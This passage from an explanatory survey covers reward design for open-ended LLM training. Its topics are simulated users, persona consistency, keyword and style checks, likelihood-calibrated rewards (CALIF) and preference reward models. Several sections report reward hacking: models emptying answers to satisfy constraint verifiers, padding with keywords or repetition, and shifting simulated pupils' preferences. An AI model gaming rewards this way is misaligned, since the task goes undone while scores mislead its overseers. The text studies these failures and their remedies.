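| Interactivity in document editing, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The maths gain over prompting is 8 more problems out of 200, which could be chance. The interactivity gains are much larger, but the LLM judge was scoring much the same quality that the models were trained to improve. A comparison on document editing gives better evidence that looking ahead matters. Models trained with the same reward components, calculated only from the immediate reply, did worse on similarity, length and interactivity.

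Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned when to ask for clarification. The original model did so for 16% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. After training on programming conversations, it did so for 53% and 28%. The gap grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model did adapt better to the question. But it also asked far more unnecessary questions, which would annoy the advanced pupil in a hurry.

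In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an anonymous assistant, the trained model also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that it asked for information it already had.

A reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) therefore estimates a separate reward for each turn. In one maths tutoring conversation, its method consistently gave the highest reward to the tutor's first reply, which fits the idea that it helps to clear up ambiguity early.

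### Rewarding a simulated user's feelings

CollabLLM's reward includes engagement but not how the user feels, whereas *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward entirely on a simulated user's feelings. DeepSeek-V3 plays each user, who has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator writes down the user's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to 10 turns and ends early if the score drops to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

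They call this a verifiable reward because the simulator derives each change in the score by set reasoning steps. These steps make the score easier to inspect, but this is much weaker verification than checking a sum because there is no correct emotion score to compare the score with.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 13.3 out of 100 on conversations of this kind before training. After training with PPO and a requirement to think before each reply, it scored 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user close to despair (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. On everyday chat, which was not part of the training, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. Its other abilities changed little. MATH500 fell from 77.8 to 76.6 and IFEval from 70.4 to 68.6, while a programming score rose slightly.

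DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the improvement mainly shows that the model learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly in that role. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the emotion scores correlate with established psychological measures of empathy, but that correlation may not hold once a model is trained to raise the scores. They checked one obvious shortcut, writing longer replies, and found that it did not by itself explain the higher scores.

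The training also moved the model from a strong leaning towards solving the user's problem to a strong leaning towards empathy, at about +4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The training scenarios were all requests for emotional support, where empathy is often the right response. A tutor trained this way might comfort the anxious pupil well but offer the same comfort to the pupil who only wants the key trick. An LLM judge did give the trained models higher marks for adapting their style, but those marks were for emotional conversations.

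Training with a more demanding simulated user lowered the model's scores. Wang and colleagues built a version of the user that revealed less about its feelings and accepted fewer of the model's approaches. The model trained with it scored 66.4 on the original test, compared with 79.2 for the model trained with the easier version. It also scored lower when both models were tested with the demanding version, at 44.7 compared with 59.6. A model that almost always fails gets little information about what would have worked.

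### Keeping a persona over many turns

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the simulated user instead, to correct two habits that make simulated people poor training partners. Simulated patients with depression often recover after a single kind reply, and simulated pupils let a teacher talk them into a learning style that is easier to teach. In earlier work, the second habit led to reward hacking, because a teaching model can raise its score by changing the pupil's preferences without teaching any better.

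An LLM judge compares every line with the description of the persona and gives it 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not. Over a conversation of T lines, the consistency score is

consistency = (number of consistent lines) / T

so one lapse in a 20-line conversation costs 0.05. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured whether lines contradicted each other and whether the persona's beliefs stayed stable, but they trained only on the comparison with the description. This was the least reliable part of the models' performance in many of the conversations. One Llama model almost never contradicted itself in casual chat, yet matched its persona in only 62% of lines.

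PPO training made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more consistent than the original model, by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% as a pupil and 37.6% as a patient. Consistency remained high in conversations of up to 60 lines, and it was higher than with SFT in all three roles. The scores come from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, though people who rated a small number of conversations also saw an improvement.

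The judge agreed with people reasonably well. Abdulhai and colleagues report average agreement of about 77% in their text and 80% in a table, compared with 69% or 73% between people. Agreement was lowest, at about 50%, on whether beliefs stayed stable in casual conversation, a score they did not use for training.

The same reward could help a tutor stay in character as a ship's cook for a whole lesson, but as with PersonaGym's consistency score, the tutor might score well while still explaining fractions like a textbook. The reward can also penalize appropriate change. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that people change their minds and adjust how they speak, and that their method may punish this. A cook who turns serious when a pupil starts to cry has adapted well, but a strict judge could count the change as a lapse.

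### How well simulated users stand in for people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested user simulators by evaluating the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user and keeping the judges and scoring rubric the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots.

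Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

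Adding personas such as an impatient user made the role-playing simulator more useful, but still less useful than the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model clearly helped only the fine-tuned simulator. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference to maths or programming. A better simulated user therefore matters most for the qualities that a correctness reward leaves out.

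CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but people preferred the result. The two projects differ in their starting models, their simulators and how they assign credit to individual replies, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Role-playing simulators can evidently work, but a high score from one doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the model.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with their human participants. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely showed real frustration. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with some simulators. An assistant trained with such simulators would get little practice with a pupil who writes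 only "idk".

In this study, simulators fine-tuned to resemble people did poorly, which appears to conflict with the findings of Suh and colleagues. One simulator sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' limited ability to follow complex role instructions, which matters more when a customer has a detailed task than in open conversation. A simulator that works well in one kind of conversation may therefore work poorly in another.

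Simulated users also rated the conversation too highly. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher scores than people did for seeming human and for willingness to use it again. GRPO would cancel out a constant excess, but if scores were inflated more for some replies than for others, such as long and well-organised ones, training would push the model towards those replies.

Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant with simulators not used in its training, as a cheaper check before a study with people. They tested assistants with a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 73.0, and the one trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8. With the role-playing simulator itself, the two had scored 88.5 and 88.7.

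## Writing rules for style and readability

Simulated users take a lot of compute to run and can behave quite differently from people. A remedy that needs less compute is to choose a countable feature that accompanies the missing quality and add its count to the reward. This works better the harder it is to raise the count without improving the quality.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

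DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. Guo and colleagues suggest that the habit came from the base model's pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages. For DeepSeek-R1 they added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the target language is English and 45 of 50 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that also tended to mix languages, once with this reward and once without it. Over about 5,000 steps, language consistency gradually declined without the reward and held steady with it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, and the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward. They kept the reward because people find the output easier to read.

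In the run without a reward for language consistency, consistency got worse. The reward slightly reduced programming performance, which may help explain this. If mixing languages sometimes helped the model reach a correct answer, the style filter would favour it.

This rule is hard to cheat because the obvious way to raise the score is to write in the target language, which is what the developers want. But it covers only one part of readability, so a confusing solution written entirely in English still earns the full reward. It also penalizes appropriate language mixing, slightly lowering the reward for each Spanish word in a Spanish lesson taught in English.

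### Checks taken from a reference answer

Most requests have no single feature like this that a program can count. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, therefore wrote separate checks for each prompt, based on good answers to it. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers for 10,000 open-ended prompts and prepared the checks before training began:

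1. It read the question and listed the key points that an answer must cover.
2. For each key point, it picked out keywords of one or two words from the reference answer. These made up about 15% of the text.
3. It wrote three to six short Python functions to test whether a response resembled the reference in length, number of paragraphs, and use of headings, lists or bold text. It also gave each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

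Jiang and colleagues discarded a prompt if its own reference answer scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

During training, a program lists the keywords in the order they appear in the response, including repeats, and does the same for the reference. For each key point, it computes

content score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, with gaps allowed. For each key point, the program takes the score of the best match among the prompt's three reference answers, then averages these scores over the key points. The style score is the total weight of the functions that the response passes. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

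Suppose the tutor's reference answer to 3/4 + 1/6 has two key points. The first, about converting the fractions, has the keywords "common denominator", "twelfths", "9/12" and "2/12", in that order. The second has one keyword, "11/12". A response that mentions 9/12, then 2/12, then the common denominator has only two of the first point's four keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/4, or 0.5, on that point. If it also gives 11/12, it scores 1 on the second point, and its content score is 0.75. If it passes style checks worth 0.7, the reward is 0.725.

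Dividing by the longer list discourages padding, because a response that recited all four keywords twice would score 4/8 = 0.5 instead of 1. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that counted only the percentage of keywords present, and the model wrote extremely long answers to cover more of them. Its average score on five benchmarks was 17.8, compared with 31.1 for the full method. This was no better than the 18.1 from training on the style checks alone, with no content reward.

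The five benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, IFEval and two others that test conversation and instruction following. The table gives the averages for three starting models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT on 10,000 answers | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT on 100,000 answers | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
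| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR did best with all three models. It beat the reward model by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and it beat SFT with ten times as many prompts by 0.6 to 1.5 points. It added 0.7% to the time for each training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

The comparison with the reward model isn't entirely equal, because RLVRR had three reference answers per prompt and the reward model had none. GPT-4.1-mini also judged most of the benchmarks, and it may give higher scores to answers that resemble those of the closely related GPT-4o-mini. But RLVRR also beat the reward model on IFEval, which needs no judge, by 37.7 to 32.8 with the smallest model.

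Jiang and colleagues found that training towards reference answers did not noticeably reduce the variety of a model's responses. They drew five responses to each prompt and measured how much the wording overlapped using Self-BLEU, where a lower score means more varied. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and Qwen's own assistant version of the model 23.7. Variety is different from adaptability, since a model can word its answer in five ways and still treat every pupil alike. RLVRR's checks come from the prompt and its references, so an anxious pupil and a hurried one who typed the same question would get the same checks.

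The style checks also cover layout rather than tone. Removing them lowered the smallest model's average from 31.1 to 28.3, so layout affects scores on these benchmarks. The content reward only checks for keywords, although Jiang and colleagues say that it covers tone, which is "implicitly captured". If "don't worry" became a keyword, the tutor could insert it as easily as the "You're doing great" in the earlier example. A ship's cook persona would count only to the extent that words such as "pie" and "galley" were on the keyword list.

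### Checkable rewards for role-play

A message in a role-play rarely has only one right reply. In *RAIDEN-R1*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore trained on questions that do, such as those about facts in the character's profile or earlier parts of the conversation. In one example, the user remembers that the character comes from Fujian province and asks which city. The reply earns 1 if it contains "Fuzhou" or an accepted variant, such as a nickname for the city, and 0 otherwise.

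Claude 3.5 extracted the keywords. When only one keyword was possible, Wang and colleagues kept it only if replies from several other models all contained it. When the wording could vary, a language model listed variants and wrote a short program to look for them. The researchers kept the program if it agreed with the model's judgement on more than seven of ten test replies.

The keyword rule accepted replies that contained the right word along with irrelevant material such as code snippets. Wang and colleagues therefore added rules to the format reward that required more than 70% of the characters to be Chinese and restricted the repetition of special tokens.

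They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,000 examples and tested it in six areas, with Claude 3.5 as the judge. The rewards targeted only the first two areas.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | SFT on the same data | GRPO with keyword rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the profile | 86.59 | 77.17 | 88.04 |
| Memory of the conversation | 80.25 | 86.92 | 88.65 |
| Claims that contradict the profile | 84.75 | 71.19 | 81.36 |
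| Limits of the role's knowledge | 62.77 | 42.68 | 51.44 |
| Moving a topic forward | 37.31 | 7.46 | 35.82 |
| Changing the topic | 86.84 | 15.79 | 84.21 |

Memory of the conversation improved by 8.4 points. The improvement in profile knowledge is much less certain, because all the scores in that row are consistent with a test of 276 questions, which would mean the model got only 4 more right. SFT again did more damage than reinforcement learning in areas the training did not target.

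Wang and colleagues describe the keyword-trained model's performance in the other four areas as comparable to the original's, but its score for staying within the limits of the role's knowledge fell by 11 points. That part of the test seems to have only about 80 questions, so the fall is roughly one and a half standard errors and could be chance. One might also expect a fall from this reward, because it gives credit for producing a fact and never for withholding one, even when the character should not know it.

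*Character-R1* tries to reward the reasoning behind a reply as well. Before answering, the model must name which of ten aspects of the character deserve attention, such as knowledge, emotion, speaking style or memory, and briefly describe each one it names. In one example, a user asks a villainous birthday cake what kind of cake she originally was. The model names "Knowledge" as its focus, describes it as "Original form", and replies that she was a fresh cream fruit cake with a pure heart.

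The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.4 × focus + 0.2 × description + 0.2 × overlap

The focus score is 1 if the model names exactly the right aspects and 0 otherwise. The description score measures how many words the model's description shares with a reference description, and the overlap score similarly compares the reply with a reference reply. Before adding the scores, the method rescales each one against its recent average for similar characters so that easy characters don't dominate training.

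Training on 650 examples from CharacterBench raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on that benchmark from 3.726 to 3.832 out of 5. Memory improved most, from 3.938 to 4.444, and factual accuracy rose from 2.356 to 2.688. But human-likeness fell from 3.120 to 3.030, and empathy from 3.097 to 3.072. With a smaller Llama model, human-likeness rose slightly, but the score for engaging the user fell from 3.320 to 2.970.

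Some of the improvement may come from the model learning what the test grades. *Character-R1* takes its focus labels from the traits that CharacterBench grades, so it rewards the model for working out what the benchmark is about to grade. Results on a second, largely multiple-choice benchmark, SocialBench, give some evidence that the skill carries over. The Qwen model's score rose from 0.727 to 0.769 out of 1, though the Llama model's rose only from 0.633 to 0.645.

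Removing one part of the reward at a time gives some idea of what each part contributes. Without the reward for overlap with reference replies, the Qwen model's human-likeness score dropped to 2.845, so copying some of the wording of natural replies probably helped it sound more natural. But its empathy score rose from 3.072 to 3.185. Two kind replies may share few words, so the model earns little of this reward for a kind reply worded differently from the reference.

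In both projects, the clearest gains were in memory or facts, where the right answer is little more than a word or label. Such gains help a model playing a ship's cook remember the name of the ship. Neither reward directly checks whether the model sounds like a ship's cook, and the closest check, for shared wording with a reference, had mixed effects.

### Reasoning that fits a pattern

A rule can also damage the ability the correctness reward is meant to improve. *CLARity* began with a problem in models rewarded for the final answer on multiple-choice law questions. As accuracy rose during training, the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the chosen option grew from 7% to 31%. For example, a model might argue against option B and then select it, which would badly confuse a pupil even when the answer is correct.

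The researchers tried to fix this with the text patterns described earlier, but these lowered validation accuracy by 11.4% and brought almost no improvement on tasks outside the training material. The model learned to imitate the appearance of a consistent explanation, which was what the patterns specified.

A small language model worked much better as the checker. It reads the reasoning without the final answer and lists the options the reasoning supports. The reward includes a penalty if that list differs from the trained model's answer or if the checker can't find a clear judgement. With the full method, which also reworks the training questions, 91.8% of responses were consistent, compared with 75.3% after ordinary training. Accuracy was about the same, at 61.3% with the full method and 61.1% with ordinary training.

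The full method still uses a fixed pattern at the start. For the first 500 training questions, it rewards responses that discuss one option at a time, which makes them easier for the checker to read. It then drops this rule so that the model doesn't become overly dependent on the layout, a real risk given how strongly boxed answers persisted in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. When the researchers skipped this first stage, responses became shorter and more superficial. The method also needs a checker that can reliably detect inconsistencies. One with 7 billion parameters caught 94% of them, while one with 1.5 billion caught only 40%, and training with the smaller one encouraged simple reasoning that a weak checker could follow.

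### Obeying the rule and ignoring the question

A response can follow a checkable instruction, such as a word limit or a required symbol, without answering the user's request, even though such instructions seem safer because a program tests exactly what the user asked for. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured both compliance and answer quality on IFBench, which adds checkable constraints to ordinary requests. A program checked the constraints, and LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

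In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its answer to a request that called for an explanation. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00, but the program gave this full marks. Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

To test whether the reward causes this, they trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 95,373 prompts with checkable constraints. The reward was the share of constraints a response satisfied. Across five set-ups, the share of responses that met the constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, and average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

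The trained model can follow a writing rule literally and still fail to do the task. One user asked for definitions of four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model put the symbols in front of the four names and defined none of them. Another user asked for a piece of code to be explained without using any word more than five times, and the whole response was "config".

The style filter helps explain this. A shorter response has fewer chances to break a rule, so if near-empty answers pass more often than full ones, training reinforces them. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and passed them afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after, so emptier answers spread even to requests the model could already handle.

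Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't depend on the response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the response satisfies the constraints, which the verifier checks. The second measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone, which the reward leaves out. "config" scores very well on the first term and very poorly on the second.

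### Adding likelihood to the reward

The obvious correction is to put the second term back. Yoon and colleagues estimate it by showing the starting model the request without the constraints and calculating the average log-probability it gives to each token of the response. They call this the likelihood, and a value closer to zero means a more predictable response. They first tried a bonus that rose directly with it:

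reward = verifier score + 0.1 × e^likelihood

with the bonus only for responses that satisfied at least one constraint. It failed in a new way. In Qwen3-1.7B, likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the verifier alone. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model finds the next repeat very easy to predict, so repetition is a cheap way to earn the bonus.

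Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. Both get a likelihood score based on the request alone. The first sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit. The reward for a new response is then:

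- **Below the range:** the verifier score with no bonus, because the response may answer the request worse than the starting model did.
- **Within the range:** the verifier score plus 0.1, provided that the response satisfies at least one constraint.
- **Above the range:** 0, because the response is suspiciously predictable.

Suppose the limits for the code question are −1.5 and −0.8. The answer "config" might have a likelihood of −5 and earn 1. A proper explanation that satisfies the constraint might have a likelihood of −1.2 and earn 1.1, and a page of repeated phrases might have a likelihood of −0.3 and earn nothing.

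Even a bonus of 0.1 can determine the whole update when all the responses pass the verifier, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of the responses earn the bonus, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. This may be why CALIF protected quality at every bonus size that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

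The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
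| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to near-empty answers, and without the upper limit, it drifted towards long, predictable text.

Across all five set-ups, CALIF raised the share of responses that met the constraints from 26.98% to 34.64% and kept average quality at 4.59. This 7.66-point gain is less than half the 18-point gain from training with the verifier alone, but much of the verifier's gain came with poor answers. On three other benchmarks, which also grade requirements that no program can check, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training with the verifier alone.

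A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.05 for Qwen3-1.7B, quality returned to 3.98, but the model met the constraints in only 23.00% of responses, hardly more than before training. The stronger penalty also limited the changes needed to meet the constraints, while CALIF lets the model change freely within the range.

The quality ratings cover helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, so these experiments don't show what happened to tone. CALIF probably helps preserve the starting model's existing manner. A tutor that normally explains fractions in full, friendly sentences would assign a high probability to that style and a much lower one to a bare "11/12". But the range comes from the starting model's own responses, so a tutor that was curt before training would get the bonus for staying curt, and could miss it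 for a warmer reply that was unlikely under the starting model.

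## Reward models trained on preferences

It is hard to write a rule that separates a reassuring reply from a hollow one, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. A reward model fitted to such preferences lets a policy train on whatever influenced people's choices, including tone and character. But the reward model gives each reply a single score, which doesn't show which qualities affected it.

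### From choices to scores

Developers usually take a language model and give it an output layer that produces one number, r, for a whole response. They assume that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank the players in a tournament from the results of their matches. Training adjusts the scores to minimize

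loss = −log P(preferred response over rejected response)

Suppose the reward model gives the tutor's warm answer a score of 1.2 and the curt answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers the warm answer is 69%. If the judge picks the warm answer, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge picks the curt answer, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Either way, the update raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the other. The update is proportional to the prediction's error, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

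Adding 10 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. A 3 on one prompt may belong to a better response than a 5 on another. This isn't a problem in GRPO, because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

Disagreement between judges causes more trouble. If 70% of them prefer the warm answer, the loss is lowest when the two answers' scores differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model has then learned the 70–30 split correctly, but the policy maximizes the score instead of reproducing the split. A difference of 0.85 at β = 0.05 in the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the warm answer by more than 20 million, so the 30% who wanted the curt answer would almost never get it.

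If equal numbers of anxious and hurried pupils typed the same question but preferred opposite answers, their choices would cancel out and the reward model would give both answers the same score, even though every pupil had a clear preference. A reward model can favour answers adapted to the pupil only if the prompt contains some sign of who is asking.

A single score also hides trade-offs between qualities. Suppose a reward model learns to give 1.0 for correctness, 0.7 for warmth and 0.5 for a tidy layout. A warm, tidy, wrong answer then scores 1.2 and a plain correct one scores 1.0, so the policy learns to prefer the wrong answer.

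Preference data doesn't always determine a reward model's weights. If the preferred response in every training pair is one step warmer and one step longer, the loss depends only on the sum of the weights on warmth and length. A reward model that scores only length can then fit the choices exactly as well as one that scores only warmth, though it would train a tutor to be long-winded rather than kind.

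### DeepSeek's helpfulness model

Guo and colleagues took several precautions against such biases when they built the helpfulness model for DeepSeek-R1. They collected 66,000 pairs of responses to questions outside the reasoning domains. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order because LLM judges can favour a response for its position. Guo and colleagues averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a score difference greater than 1. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses comparable across the dataset.

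Each of these precautions is incomplete. If the order was chosen at random for each judgement, about one pair in eight had the same order in all four. Matching lengths across the whole dataset still lets long answers win on one kind of request and lose on another. Dropping close pairs removes noise but may also remove pairs that differed mainly in tone, which the judge's instructions did not mention.

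The reward model has the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus the extra output for the score. It scores only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate safety model, trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe", evaluates the reasoning as well. A tutor trained this way could be brusque in its reasoning without lowering the reward model's score, provided that its reply to the pupil was kind.

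Guo and colleagues still saw what they call reward hacking when they trained with the helpfulness model. In a run of about 700 steps, the model's score kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, probably by no more than about 8 percentage points, since the plotted scale covers only 28% to 36%. They attribute this to biases or errors in the reward model.

The two curves don't prove reward hacking, because they could look the same if the replies had become more helpful while the model forgot some of what it knew about programming. People's ratings of the later replies would show which happened. Hacking would require a better reward model, while forgetting would require keeping programming problems in the training mix.

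Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because of the risk of reward hacking. Stopping early limits how far the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model, but it does not remove the flaw. They regard scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward as an open problem.

### Reasoning before open-ended answers

Bhaskar and colleagues, whose models reasoned at length about everyday requests, call their method RLMT, for reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. If x is the prompt, z the reasoning and y the response, training maximizes the average of

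r(x, y)

where r is the reward model's score. As in DeepSeek's design, the reward model doesn't see z. The only change from RLVR is that r replaces the check against a reference answer.

Most of their models first learned the format from 6,000 examples in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a simulated chain of thought and then an answer. Reinforcement learning then used 7,500 real user requests to a chatbot and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares each model with a counterpart that answered directly. The chat column averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100.

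| Starting model | Chat, direct | Chat, with reasoning | Creative writing, direct | Creative writing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 |

Reasoning raised the chat average in all four pairs and the creative-writing score in three. In three pairs, it lowered scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 1.6 to 5.5 points.

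Before reinforcement learning, the Llama-Instruct model tended to use its reasoning to plan a reply as a checklist of sections and subsections. Afterwards, it more often began by listing the constraints in the request, grouped ideas into themes, and revised earlier parts of the plan. Considering the request before writing could plausibly make the model more adaptable, although the benchmarks don't isolate this effect.

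The choice of reward model mattered much more than whether the model reasoned. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B run with two other reward models: ArmoRM, which they consider weaker, and a newer version of Skywork.

| Reward model | Chat average | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 11.5 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | 14.8 | 63.3 | 54.6 |
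| Skywork V1 | 35.4 | 80.9 | 61.7 |
| Skywork V2 | 39.0 | 80.4 | 47.7 |

With ArmoRM, chat improved slightly, but creative writing fell 12 points below its starting level. A preference reward can therefore damage the kind of quality that developers use it to protect. Two of Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, on obscure facts and on following instructions, support their conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. However, the strongest reward model also produced the lowest MMLU-Redux score, 13 points below the starting level.

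The choice of prompts also mattered, as it did in the controlled comparison by Yin and colleagues. When Bhaskar and colleagues drew prompts at random from a math-heavy general training set, the average chat score fell from 35.4 to 25.5.

### Recognizing good writing

When one response contains a mistake and the other doesn't, a reward model can pick the better one without judging style. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this shortcut. They had 20 language models write responses to creative requests in English and Chinese, and filtered out about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 response pairs in eight genres, including poetry, humour and role-play.

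Four reward models that output only a score picked the preferred response 52.7% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The abstract attributes this figure to such models in general and compares it with the two averages above, but the three models of this type averaged about 65% over both languages, and the weakest scored 50.3% in Chinese.

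The averages make ordinary reward models look more uniformly bad than they were. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far too high to be luck. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor judgement of poetry is no surprise. Its English scores are also identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out both sets of scores would raise the average only to 54.7%.

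Ying and colleagues also report large differences between genres, with AceMath-7B scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 11 poems and 13 role-plays, of which AceMath-7B apparently got 2 and 8 right. With so few examples, the differences are weak evidence, and the role-play results, which would bear most directly on persona, are too uncertain to use.

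The benchmark is also a poor measure of real disagreement, because the selection of pairs removed much of it. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the scores were at least 1 point apart. With three annotators, two must agree unless somebody scores a tie, so the score gap was probably the more demanding condition. One annotator in three could still have disagreed with the official answer, in which case even a perfect model of individual taste would score below 100%. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, human raters agreed with one another only 69% to 73% of the time on whether a line fitted a persona. A reward model that matches 75% of such judgements may be close to the highest accuracy possible.

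A reward model that scores poorly on WritingPreferenceBench may still be useful for training. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was right on only 53.1% of English pairs, yet in RLMT, training with Skywork V1, from the same family, raised Llama-3.1-8B's creative-writing score from 75.1 to 80.9. Early in training, responses probably differ in coarse ways that the reward model can detect, such as whether they finish the story. WritingPreferenceBench contains only competent responses, which are closer to those a reward model has to compare late in training, when hacking also becomes more likely.

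The language models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since included 263 of the pairs in a larger test of LLM judges.

### Matching one person's style

Part of the disagreement between raters goes away if the reward model is built to score texts for a particular person's taste. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, built a reward model that reads a sample of one person's writing and two new texts, analyses the style of each, and then scores how well each new text matches the sample.

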